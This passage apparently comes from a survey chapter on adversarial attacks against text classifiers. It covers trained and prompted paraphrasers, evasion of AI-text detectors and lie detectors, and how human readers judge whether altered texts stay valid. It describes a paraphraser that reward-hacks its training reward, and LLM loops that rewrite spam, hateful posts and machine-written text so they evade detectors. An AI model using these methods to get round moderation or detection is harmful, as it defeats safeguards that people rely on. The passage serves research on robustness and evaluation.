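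The results also varied widely between training runs. The 85.5% comes from the best of several set-ups, each judged by whichever of its three runs did best on validation data. Another set-up, which used a more varied form of beam search, reached only 37.3% on the same reviews. A third experiment is more reassuring because it averages three runs. On a BERT classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for, the paraphraser succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the beam search.

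Some of those successes are doubtful. In one, "Where does one find Rider College?" became "How does one find Rider College?", and the classifier labelled the new question as being about an abbreviation. That label is wrong, but the original label, "location", is arguably wrong too, since the new question can be read as asking for a method. Roth and colleagues present the rewrite as an example that stays close to the original meaning.

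### Do the rewrites keep their labels?

To check validity, three of the paper's authors judged rewrites of 41 financial sentences without knowing which method had produced them. By majority vote, 59% of the trained paraphraser's adversarial examples kept the original label, compared with 50% for the beam search. The untrained paraphraser's examples all kept the label, but it had produced adversarial examples for far fewer texts.

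With so few originals, a nine-point gap is weak evidence that the paraphraser preserves labels better than the search. The stronger finding is that about half of the examples from both methods failed, although all had passed the same five constraints. The 59% also can't be used to discount the 88.1% in the table, because it comes from a different run, chosen for more varied output. It also counts individual rewrites, whereas an attacker with 27 candidates for one sentence needs only one that keeps the label.

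The paper's examples suggest why so many failed. The dataset labels the sentence "In addition, the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs" as negative for an investor. The trained model's rewrites include "the company will also see success in reducing a maximum of 10 jobs" and "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs". The classifier labelled these positive, and many readers would agree. The rewrites can pass the contradiction test because they don't contradict the original, but they add a favourable judgement.

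### How the model exploited its reward

The reward only approximates what the researchers wanted, so training also produces rewrites that earn a high reward but aren't what they wanted. Roth and colleagues collected examples from training, all rewrites of the review "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". One rewrite stopped before "fails", leaving only the praise. Another deleted "fails to", which reversed the verdict. Others repeated "and" up to the maximum length, appended a phone number, switched two words into French, or ended with "but why?".

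The researchers added the last two of the five constraints in the table because of this behaviour. Early versions of the model produced very short sentences, so they added the limit on length, which also blocks the rewrite that stopped before "fails". The model had also learned to soften any verdict by starting with "although" or ending with "nonetheless", so they banned such phrases.

The ban did not stop the model from using the same strategy. One review said that a film "suffers from unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of its own quirky hipness". After training with the ban, the model repeated the criticism almost unchanged and added "but there is something" at the end. In another set-up it wrote that the characters "may even have" a sense of hipness. The same phrases recur across many rewrites. Roth and colleagues conclude that the model had learned which phrases affect sentiment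 in general and inserted them wherever they fitted. They would have preferred paraphrases tailored to each text. A defender could look for a handful of stock phrases far more easily than for paraphrases that differ each time.

### Rewriting by prompted language models

A large language model can rewrite text without being trained for the attack. Sultana and colleagues used several copies of such a model in a loop. One copy explains why the target gave a text its label, another turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text, a third carries them out, and a fourth scores the result for similarity to the original. If the rewrite fails to fool the target or falls below the similarity threshold, the loop starts again with that result as feedback, up to eight times. In a simpler version, one copy does the explaining, planning and rewriting. Both versions need only the target's labels.

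The targets were language models instructed to detect spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and false news. With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the full loop succeeded on 96.8% of hateful posts, 75.0% of toxic comments, 65.5% of false news statements and 51.5% of spam text messages. The simpler version did about as well except on spam, where it succeeded on 25.3%. It cost 1.5 cents per text, compared with 7 cents for the full loop. An earlier method called PromptAttack, which prompts a language model for typos, synonyms or a simple paraphrase, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in any of these tasks, even with its quality filters switched off.

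That contrast is good evidence that small edits no longer have much effect on such targets and that guided rewriting does. It is weaker evidence about how often the targets were wrong, because the only constraint was a similarity score from another language model, and no independent readers rated the results. Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewrites themselves and found that the hateful and toxic ones had become less aggressive, and that whether they were still offensive often depended on context. They suggest that the attacking model avoids slang because slang readily triggers detection. If a rewrite no longer contains the insult, "not hateful" is the correct label, so the attack's validity is most in doubt on a task where it has its highest success rate.

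Keeping the original meaning is now harder than producing fluent text. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes rewriting the abstracts of scientific papers to influence the scores that language models give the papers as reviewers. People rated how well the rewrites kept the original meaning and how natural they sounded, each on a scale from 0 to 2. For comparison, the study included PAIR, a method for getting language models to break their safety rules, which constrains neither meaning nor naturalness. PAIR's abstracts still received moderate scores for naturalness, because a language model had written them, but they did not keep the original meaning.

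Studies of attacks on misinformation detectors also differ in what they use human readers to check. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) includes manual annotation of meaning and naturalness. Bethany and colleagues used readers only to set the thresholds of their automatic checks, not to judge the attack's output.

### When the label depends on a text's origin

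When a language model rewrites machine-written text to evade detection, the correct label remains "machine-written" even if the meaning changes, but it is unclear whether the text is still useful to the person submitting it.

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) applied the same idea as Roth and colleagues to this task. They used reinforcement learning to train a paraphraser against several detectors at once, while requiring it to stay close to the original meaning. After the attack, four detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of human writing, caught an average of 2.4% of machine-written texts, barely more than the 1% expected from flagging texts at random. The attack also worked on detectors not used in training. Ranganath and Ramesh assessed quality with automatic measures and a language-model judge, and claimed only "nontrivial semantic overlap". *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025)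 uses a trained detector to steer a paraphraser and reports lower detection across eight detectors of several kinds, including two that look for watermarks, statistical marks placed in a text during generation. GPT-4o rated the quality of the paraphrases.

*Beyond Global Scalars* covers rewrites by six frontier language models using 36 methods. The rewrites fooled at least one leading detector between 42.3% and 78.2% of the time, depending on the method. Three human annotators reviewed 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and on topic. Staying on topic is an easy standard to meet, but it may be enough for a student who wants an acceptable essay.

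### Making lies look true

In lie detection from text, labels also depend on a text's origin. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 243 true stories people wrote about their own lives and 262 fabricated ones that other people made up from short summaries of real events. Language models rewrote only the fabricated stories, at roughly the same length, with one attempt each and no feedback.

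In the first experiment, GPT-4-turbo rewrote the stories to look truthful to people. This hardly affected the classifiers. A simple one based on counts of words and short phrases stayed at about 64% accuracy, and a fine-tuned language model fell from 78% to 71% at worst. In the second experiment, GPT-4o received the simple classifier's confidence in each story and the ten word stems that influenced it most, such as "ago", "year" and "recent". The simple classifier's accuracy fell to 51%. When GPT-4o instead aimed its rewrites at people by adding detail, accuracy was almost unchanged at 63%.

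Human judges showed the reverse pattern. They rated how detailed each story was from 0 to 10, since true stories tend to contain more detail. True stories averaged 7.07 and lies rewritten for the classifier averaged 6.53, so the ratings still separated them to some extent. Lies rewritten for people averaged 6.93, compared with 6.87 for true stories in the same comparison, so the ratings did not distinguish them.

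The 51% accuracy includes the classifier's results on true stories, which were not altered and of which it recognised only 46%. Rewriting the fabricated stories lowered their detection rate from 80% to 55%. If no rewrite turned a wrong answer into a right one, the attack success rate was about 31%, which is substantial for a single attempt. But accuracy fell to chance level in large part because the classifier was weak to begin with.

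To check that the rewrites kept the meaning, Kleinberg and colleagues measured embedding similarity, which averaged 0.91 for rewrites aimed at people and 0.95 for those aimed at the classifier. They also asked 244 readers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether each story followed realistically from the summary behind it. The untouched fabrications scored 3.89 and the two kinds of rewrite 3.83 and 3.85. The readers did not compare the rewrites with the original stories, so a rewrite could change every detail missing from the two- or three-sentence summary and still score well.

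### People and language models on the same task

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared people and a language model, Llama 3.3, as attackers, using stories from the same collection. The target was a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier with 78% accuracy, and the researchers used only statements that it had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8. Each attacker had up to ten attempts at one statement and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. The rewrite had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. The researchers also had Llama paraphrase statements once, using a prompt that didn't mention lies or classifiers.

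| Attacker | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, plain paraphrase, one attempt | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Across both kinds of statement combined, people succeeded 52% of the time and Llama 54%. These similar overall rates obscure the difference between the two attackers and how vulnerable the classifier is to disguised lies.

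The plain paraphrases show how much of the effect comes from rewriting alone. Over a third of the lies passed as true after one paraphrase with no adversarial aim, so a person who just asks a language model to tidy up a false statement has a fair chance of getting it past this classifier. Mentioning the aim raised the rate by 18 percentage points, and further attempts with feedback raised it by another 37. A rewriting attack's success rate is hard to interpret without this kind of control. Few of the other studies include one, though Roth and colleagues do with their untrained paraphraser.

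The result was lopsided because Llama made much the same changes whether it was disguising a lie or a truth. It wrote more complex sentences, with more sensory and contextual detail and fewer words about thinking, and the classifier mostly took the rewritten statements for truth. People added such detail when disguising a lie and removed it when disguising a truth. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training language models to be helpful and honest may have left them without a usable idea of how liars write, but they did not test this. The imbalance was smaller with Qwen 3, an alternative attacker, which lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 35 percentage points on lies and 17 on truths, compared with 60 and 10 for Llama.

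A separate group of 349 readers rated how well each statement followed from its summary. Llama's rewrites averaged 3.66, about the same as the originals at 3.56, but people's rewrites averaged only 3.15. The researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites before comparing the attacks, so the human success rates cover only the highest-rated three-quarters. The check is also less reassuring for true stories than for fabricated ones, because adding an invented detail makes a true story partly false, and a classifier that labels it deceptive is then partly correct.

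## Checking the results with human readers

An attack can pass every automatic filter and still produce text that readers would reject. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an entry in a shared task on fooling misinformation classifiers. The attack was effective against the automated systems, but when people read a sample of the altered texts, they judged that only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. This was a hard case, because the sample came from a single fact-checking dataset and nearly all of it targeted a classifier that had already been adversarially trained.

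Few papers check their output carefully. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 15 attacks. Three papers used no human readers and eight used fewer than ten, including the TextFooler paper, which used two. More recently, *destroR*, which tests attacks on Bangla classifiers, relied on a similarity threshold and left human evaluation to future work.

### Three questions and a baseline

A text can keep its label but lose its meaning, or keep its meaning but look tampered with. A reader check therefore needs a separate question for each property:

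- **Label.** The reader sees one text on its own and labels it. The share of altered texts that get the original label measures validity.
- **Tampering.** The reader sees one text on its own and says whether a person wrote it or a computer altered it.
- **Meaning.** The reader sees both versions, with the changes highlighted, and rates whether the changes preserve the meaning.

The wording of the question about meaning affects readers' answers. Morris and colleagues recruited readers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, which offers a ready-made form asking how similar two sentences are. People tend to rate sentences that share most of their words as similar even when the meanings differ, so this form overstates how well attacks that swap a few words preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked readers how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "the changes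 between these two passages preserve the original meaning".

Workers can misread even a clear question. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that many workers in a trial run thought replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers added a note explaining that the question was not whether both words fit the same context. They also mixed in test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to these.

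Unaltered texts provide a baseline, since readers mislabel some of them and suspect that others have been altered. Participants should not see both versions of a text before answering the label and tampering questions, because the original reveals the answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues first showed each participant five altered texts and five unrelated unaltered ones, one at a time. Altered texts appeared beside their originals only in the last part of the questionnaire.

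Readers may also need training. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of altered texts for several language tasks, gave crowd workers 20 practice items with answers and kept only the workers who got at least 85% right. Five workers then labelled each altered text, and the benchmark included a text only if at least four of them gave it the original label.

*EST-PRM* (2026), which attacks models that grade mathematical reasoning, is a good example of how to report such a check. Three annotators judged 500 items covering every type of attack, without knowing which attack had produced each item or how the target model had scored it. The paper reports how well the annotators agreed and excludes the invalid items from its results. A sample that large is worth the effort because smaller samples give less precise estimates. If 72 of 100 altered texts keep their labels, the 95% confidence interval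 for the true share runs from about 63% to 81%.

### Tuning an attack to its readers

Morris and colleagues used such surveys to examine TextFooler and the genetic attack. They took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings per example. They required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree") to consider meaning preserved, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

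LanguageTool, rather than human readers, checked the grammar. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people rarely make. For example, "a" or "an" before a plural noun occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

Readers saw a shuffled mix of original and TextFooler-altered sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and judged whether each had been tampered with. They were right 69.2% of the time, flagging 57% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals. The 69.2% is their accuracy over both kinds of sentence, though later papers sometimes cite it as the share of altered texts that looked suspicious.

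The researchers then looked for thresholds that would satisfy readers. They raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 after people rated pairs of words at different levels of embedding similarity. For whole sentences, they measured similarity with a version of BERT tuned for that purpose, generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and had readers rate 100 from each. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The researchers added these two thresholds and LanguageTool to TextFooler and called the result TextFooler-Adj. The table shows how readers rated the two attacks, how often each succeeded against BERT, and what happened when the researchers removed one filter at a time.

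| | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler-Adj | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TextFooler-Adj | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TextFooler-Adj without word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| TextFooler-Adj without sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
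| TextFooler-Adj without grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word threshold blocked the most attacks. On the long IMDB reviews, removing it restored the full success rate even though sentence similarity still had to reach 0.98. The grammar checker made little difference. Readers found the stricter attack's output harder to spot, and their accuracy was 58.8%. However, the Yelp examples still scored just below the minimum score for preserving meaning.

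The paper prints ten randomly chosen attempts on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. TextFooler fooled the classifier in nine of them. TextFooler-Adj fooled it in one, by changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", where TextFooler's version has "clever smithereens".

These constraints affected the results far more than the search method did. On Rotten Tomatoes with the strict constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of reviews and the greedy search on 10.6%. With TextFooler's original constraints, the figures were 95.0% and 91.1%. The genetic search succeeded more often in both cases, but it used about 42 times as many queries with the original constraints (3,226 against 77) and over 160 times as many with the strict ones (4,432 against 27).

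Morris and colleagues also tested whether better adversarial examples make better training data. They attacked all 9,595 reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes training set, which produced 7,382 adversarial examples from TextFooler and 825 from TextFooler-Adj. They then retrained BERT with each set added to the original training data. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and TextFooler-Adj's slightly raised it. Averaged over five training runs, neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain in robustness from training on TextFooler's examples. Morris and colleagues suggest this might have come from a single lucky run, because robustness varied a lot between runs.

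### Nine attacks compared

In a much larger survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 378 people judged over 3,000 original and altered texts. The altered texts came from nine word-changing attacks that had fooled classifiers of film and Yelp reviews. In the table, FGA and IGA are later versions of the genetic attack, Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its first author, and PSO combines HowNet with particle swarm search. The last column gives the average rating for whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

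| Attack | Given the intended label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
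| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Readers mislabelled 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate. For TextFooler the gap is only 3 points, which is not statistically significant. The gap is largest for BAE and CLARE, where readers' accuracy of 55.4% is barely better than guessing between two labels.

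An attack's texts could look natural without being valid. Readers suspected BAE's texts less often than those of any other attack except FGA, yet BAE's texts were among the least likely to keep their labels, as one would expect of replacements from a masked language model. Changing more words made texts more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they kept their labels. Limiting the number of changed words may therefore make an attack's texts look more natural without making them more valid.

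Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". When they suspected a text, they picked out 45% of the altered words.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors, but they may have read the answers backwards. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that the reader saw no errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts in the "yes" group and 73.0% of those in the "no" group. If they mistook "yes" for a report of errors, readers were in fact more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors. A similar mistake would also explain the odd result that BERT-Attack had the fewest reported errors when readers saw its texts alone and the most when they saw them beside the originals.

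The survey covered only sentiment in English texts of up to 50 words. It also sampled texts as evenly as possible by the share of words changed, up to 40%, so the averages may not match what the attacks normally produce.

### Why another study rejected almost everything

Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on AG News and Yelp, then had people judge 100 word swaps from each attack. Readers saw each swap in an 11-word fragment and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was above about 5, or "somewhat agree". By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

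Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$p(\text{valid})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,q^i,$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of valid swaps. With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is about 6%, and with three it is 1.4%. Over all the successful attacks this comes to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

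Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 85.9% of TextFooler's examples were valid, but by "valid" they mean that readers gave the text its original label. A film review in Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, shows that a word swap can change a text's meaning without changing its label. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. The swap clearly changes the meaning, but readers of the whole altered review still gave its sentiment an average of 1.0, the most negative score possible. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about meaning, their readers gave the nine attacks an average of only 2.11 out of 4, which fits much better with what Hauser and colleagues found.

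The multiplication also lowers the estimate, because it assumes that good and bad swaps are scattered at random across texts. Good swaps may instead cluster in texts that are easy to paraphrase. If 24% of the texts contained only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their figures are generous anyway, because readers are probably less forgiving of a sentence with several changes. But when Zhou and colleagues had people judge whole texts in their pilot, about 12% of BAE's successful examples kept their meaning. Although the data were different, this suggests that the 1% estimate is too low.

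### People as attackers

People might make better substitutions than programs do. Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 crowd workers to attack a sentiment classifier by changing single words in IMDB reviews, without adding or deleting any. The screen showed how much each word affected the classifier's prediction and updated its confidence after every change. The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could make any substitution, and on 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. A separate group of readers then rated the sentiment of the results. In the table, the fourth column is the product of the second and third, and the last gives the average number of queries for successful examples that kept their sentiment.

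| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment | Both (approximate) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

The workers kept the original sentiment in 90% of their failed attempts but only 58% of their successful ones, so they seem to have often fooled the classifier by actually changing the sentiment. Among successful examples that kept the sentiment, readers' judgments of naturalness did not differ significantly between the workers' reviews and the programs'.

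Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed, but their figure of 11 queries leaves out those used to produce the word-importance display. The display takes about one query per word, which would make up most of the total for a long review. People were also slow, taking an average of 111 minutes to attack four reviews.

The programs often kept the sentiment of IMDB reviews partly because the reviews are long. TextFooler changed 8.4% of the words, which leaves most of a long review's opinions in place. BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of these reviews, but only 55.4% of the short texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues kept their labels.

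### Degrees of suspicion

If readers can only label a text as altered or unaltered, their answers don't distinguish a likely typing error from an obvious machine substitution. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), had readers rate film-review sentences from 1 (certain that a person wrote the text with no computer alteration) to 5 (certain that a computer had altered it). They altered sentences with TextFooler, BAE, a genetic attack and an attack that makes typing errors, and collected 3,715 ratings. Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42. The sentences altered by BAE and by the typing-error attack looked the most suspicious.

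The share of suspicious texts depends on the cut-off. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, readers suspected 27% of the altered sentences. If every rating above 1 counts, they suspected 71%, which Tonni and colleagues compare with the 60.33% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But with this lower cut-off, readers also suspected 61% of the unaltered sentences, compared with 21.43% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. The gap between altered and unaltered texts was about 10 percentage points with either cut-off, while Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues both found gaps of nearly 40. It isn't clear why the graded scale gave such a small gap.

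Readers also disagreed with one another. Of the 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 got the same score from all three. A smaller check with three of the researchers' colleagues found about the same level of disagreement, so carelessness among the crowd workers probably doesn't explain it. Telling readers that most of the sentences had been altered raised the average rating from 2.35 to 2.60 but barely changed how the attacks ranked.

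Automatic measures of similarity to the original were poor substitutes for these ratings. The correlation was −0.06 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and −0.09 for BERTScore. A model that Tonni and colleagues trained on the ratings reached 0.515. They added it to TextFooler as a filter and tested it on 23 texts for which it had predicted high suspicion. Readers shown both versions preferred the filtered one in 18 cases. The filter seems to help with TextFooler's worst output, but 23 hand-picked cases are little evidence of its effect on typical texts.

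Side-by-side ratings show that a few kinds of mistake explain little of readers' suspicion of altered texts. In a study of odd perturbations, Tonni and colleagues had readers compare 1,800 customer reviews altered by TextFooler with the originals and rate them from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Texts with altered names averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 overall. One such change turned cables imported from "china" into cables from "porcelain". Inconsistent word endings and foreign words had no significant effect, and all three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Banning these changes would remove some glaring mistakes but leave most of the differences that readers notice.

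### Language models in place of readers

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. Chiang and Lee tested this in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) by giving ChatGPT and three certified English teachers the same questions. The questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, covered 100 AG News headlines altered by each of three attacks.

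| Headlines | Fluency, teachers | Fluency, ChatGPT | Meaning, teachers | Meaning, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.55 | 4.32 | – | 5.00 |
| TextFooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT's ratings were usually more lenient than the teachers', but they also indicated that all three attacks damaged the headlines and that BAE damaged them least. Ratings like these can be good enough for ranking attacks but still let through too many texts when a fixed score is the cutoff for acceptability.

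BAE's lead here is surprising because it scored poorly on meaning in the other two surveys. The task may partly explain the difference, since BAE can flip a sentiment label by replacing a word with its opposite, which is less likely to work on news topics. Hauser and colleagues also included AG News, but they rated single swaps, and a headline with one bad swap could still score fairly well as a whole.

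Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how suspicious texts looked and concluded that it was better at detecting altered text than at predicting which texts people would find suspicious.

A language-model judge also needs a baseline. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the fluency of film reviews altered by their label-only attack, and 38.0% passed, compared with 28.4% to 34.5% for four rival attacks. Their results don't include a matching figure for unaltered reviews, so it is hard to tell how much of the low fluency comes from the attacks. Some papers also use human evaluators. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), two people and GPT-4 compared an attack based on a language model with TextFooler and BAE. They found the language-model attack's examples the most natural, and the human evaluators also found them more valid, but two people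 are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Is BERT robust?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is "a lot more robust" than research on attacks suggests. Besides the reader ratings, they point to a flaw in how TextFooler checks sentence similarity. Like BAE, it compares each new version with the previous one. When they made it compare every version with the original at nearly the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, the rates fell to 7.5% and 11.1%, close to those Morris and colleagues found with their own thresholds.

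This is strong evidence that attacks like TextFooler rarely succeed with close synonyms, but weaker evidence that BERT seldom makes mistakes on altered text. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler fooled a similar classifier on almost every review, and readers assigned 93% of the altered reviews their original sentiment, so the classifier was wrong about those reviews even if the wording was clumsy. Whether these mistakes matter depends on whether the attacker needs natural text.

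Strict thresholds also reject some good examples. Hauser and colleagues criticise the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 used by Morris and colleagues because readers in their own study accepted some swaps with lower scores. A success rate of 5% or 10% under strict thresholds therefore counts only the examples that this search finds and this filter accepts.

*Adversarial GLUE* shows that some examples survive very demanding checks. Filtering cut the average success rates of its automatic attacks across five tasks from 42–71% to 2–7%. Readers caused only part of this drop, because an example also had to fool all three models used to build the benchmark, and attacks on words could change at most 15% of them. Newly trained models still did badly on the altered texts that remained. On sentiment, a large version of BERT labelled 33.0% correctly, and ALBERT, the best model tested, labelled 66.8% correctly.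 These figures overstate how often such models fail, because the texts were selected for having fooled similar models. They do show that the mistakes carry over to other models and that readers don't share them.

Misspellings remained particularly effective after filtering. On four of the five tasks, TextBugger then had the highest success rate of the attacks that alter words. Before filtering, readers also agreed far more on the sentiment of TextBugger's texts than on that of TextFooler's, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.50 compared with 0.20. The argument that BERT is robust is based on synonyms, and these results suggest that it does not extend to misspelled words.

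## Measuring how robust a classifier is

The number of labels an attack flips can overstate or understate a classifier's weakness. It includes altered texts whose original labels are no longer correct, and it leaves out failures the attack did not find.

### From flipped labels to valid failures

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly and an attack flips 720 of those. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%, and the accuracy under attack is 180/1,000, or 18%. Readers then label the 720 altered texts and give the original label to 60% of them. That leaves 432 valid failures, or 48% of the attacked texts:

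$$\text{valid success rate}=\text{attack success rate}\times\text{validity rate}=0.80\times0.60=0.48.$$

If only valid failures count, the classifier is still right on 468 of the 1,000 texts, or 46.8%. This probably overstates its robustness, because on the 288 texts whose flips the readers rejected, the attack stopped at its first flip without searching for one they might accept. Readers also usually check only a sample of the flips. If they accept 60 out of 100, sampling error alone means that the valid success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 55%.

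The correction matters more for some attacks than for others. One method Hu and colleagues tried on Jev adds wrong answer options that differ from the right one in a single detail. A validity review lowered its success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%, because many of the new options restated the correct answer.

Some evaluations instead combine attack success and text quality into a single score. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* uses BODEGA, a benchmark for misinformation classifiers that multiplies three numbers for each text: whether the label flipped (0 or 1), similarity in meaning, and similarity in characters. An attack that flips every text, with the two similarities multiplying to 0.4, gets the same average score as one that flips half the texts, with the similarities multiplying to 0.8. Reporting the three numbers separately is more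 informative, but none of them replaces a validity rate based on readers' judgments.

### What a report has to state

To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know:

- which texts the evaluator attacked and how many, the exact version of the classifier, and its accuracy on the unaltered texts;
- every acceptability constraint and its threshold, and whether each test compares the altered text with the original or with the previous version;
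- whether the attacker saw labels, confidence scores or gradients, and whether preparing the attack took more access than running it;
- the limit on queries per text and the average number used, including queries spent on ranking words or training a paraphraser;
- how many attempts each text received, and whether one success was enough;
- what share of the flips readers accepted as valid, how many they checked, and how they labelled unaltered texts.

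Allowing more attempts per question can by itself nearly double the measured success rate of attacks. Hu and colleagues ran twelve attack methods against Jev. The average success rate over all question-method pairs was 46.3%, but at least one method succeeded on 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly. The second figure is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) gives a good example of a fully stated search budget. Its targets are models that score texts, such as search rankers, and an attack that edits words succeeds if an irrelevant text ends up at the top. At each step the search keeps 16 versions of the text and tries 16 changes to each, for up to 512 steps, which makes at most about 131,000 candidates. The paper also reports the average number of steps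 to success, counting a failed attack as 512, to distinguish a model that fails immediately from one that withstands hundreds of steps.

Language models may answer the same request differently each time, so without a baseline error rate, an evaluator could mistake random variation for a small effect of an attack. Hu and colleagues measured this baseline by sending each unaltered question to Jev three times, and got 4 wrong answers out of 2,388 (0.17%). They counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three answers to the altered question were wrong.

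### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly and whose predicted label no acceptable alteration can change. Each correctly labeled text that an attack flips with an acceptable alteration lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, but a failed attack does not raise the lower bound, because a better search might still succeed. In the invented example, robust accuracy is at most 46.8% and could be zero.

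Measured robustness can depend heavily on how long the attack searches. On a sample of 465 question–method pairs, Hu and colleagues flipped 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions with a single proposed edit and 43.2% with the full search. Tamber and colleagues also found that models can look misleadingly robust under small budgets. Plotting the attack's success rate against the number of queries is therefore more useful than reporting one number, because the plot shows whether the rate was still rising when the budget ran out.

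### Confidence scores that mislead the attack

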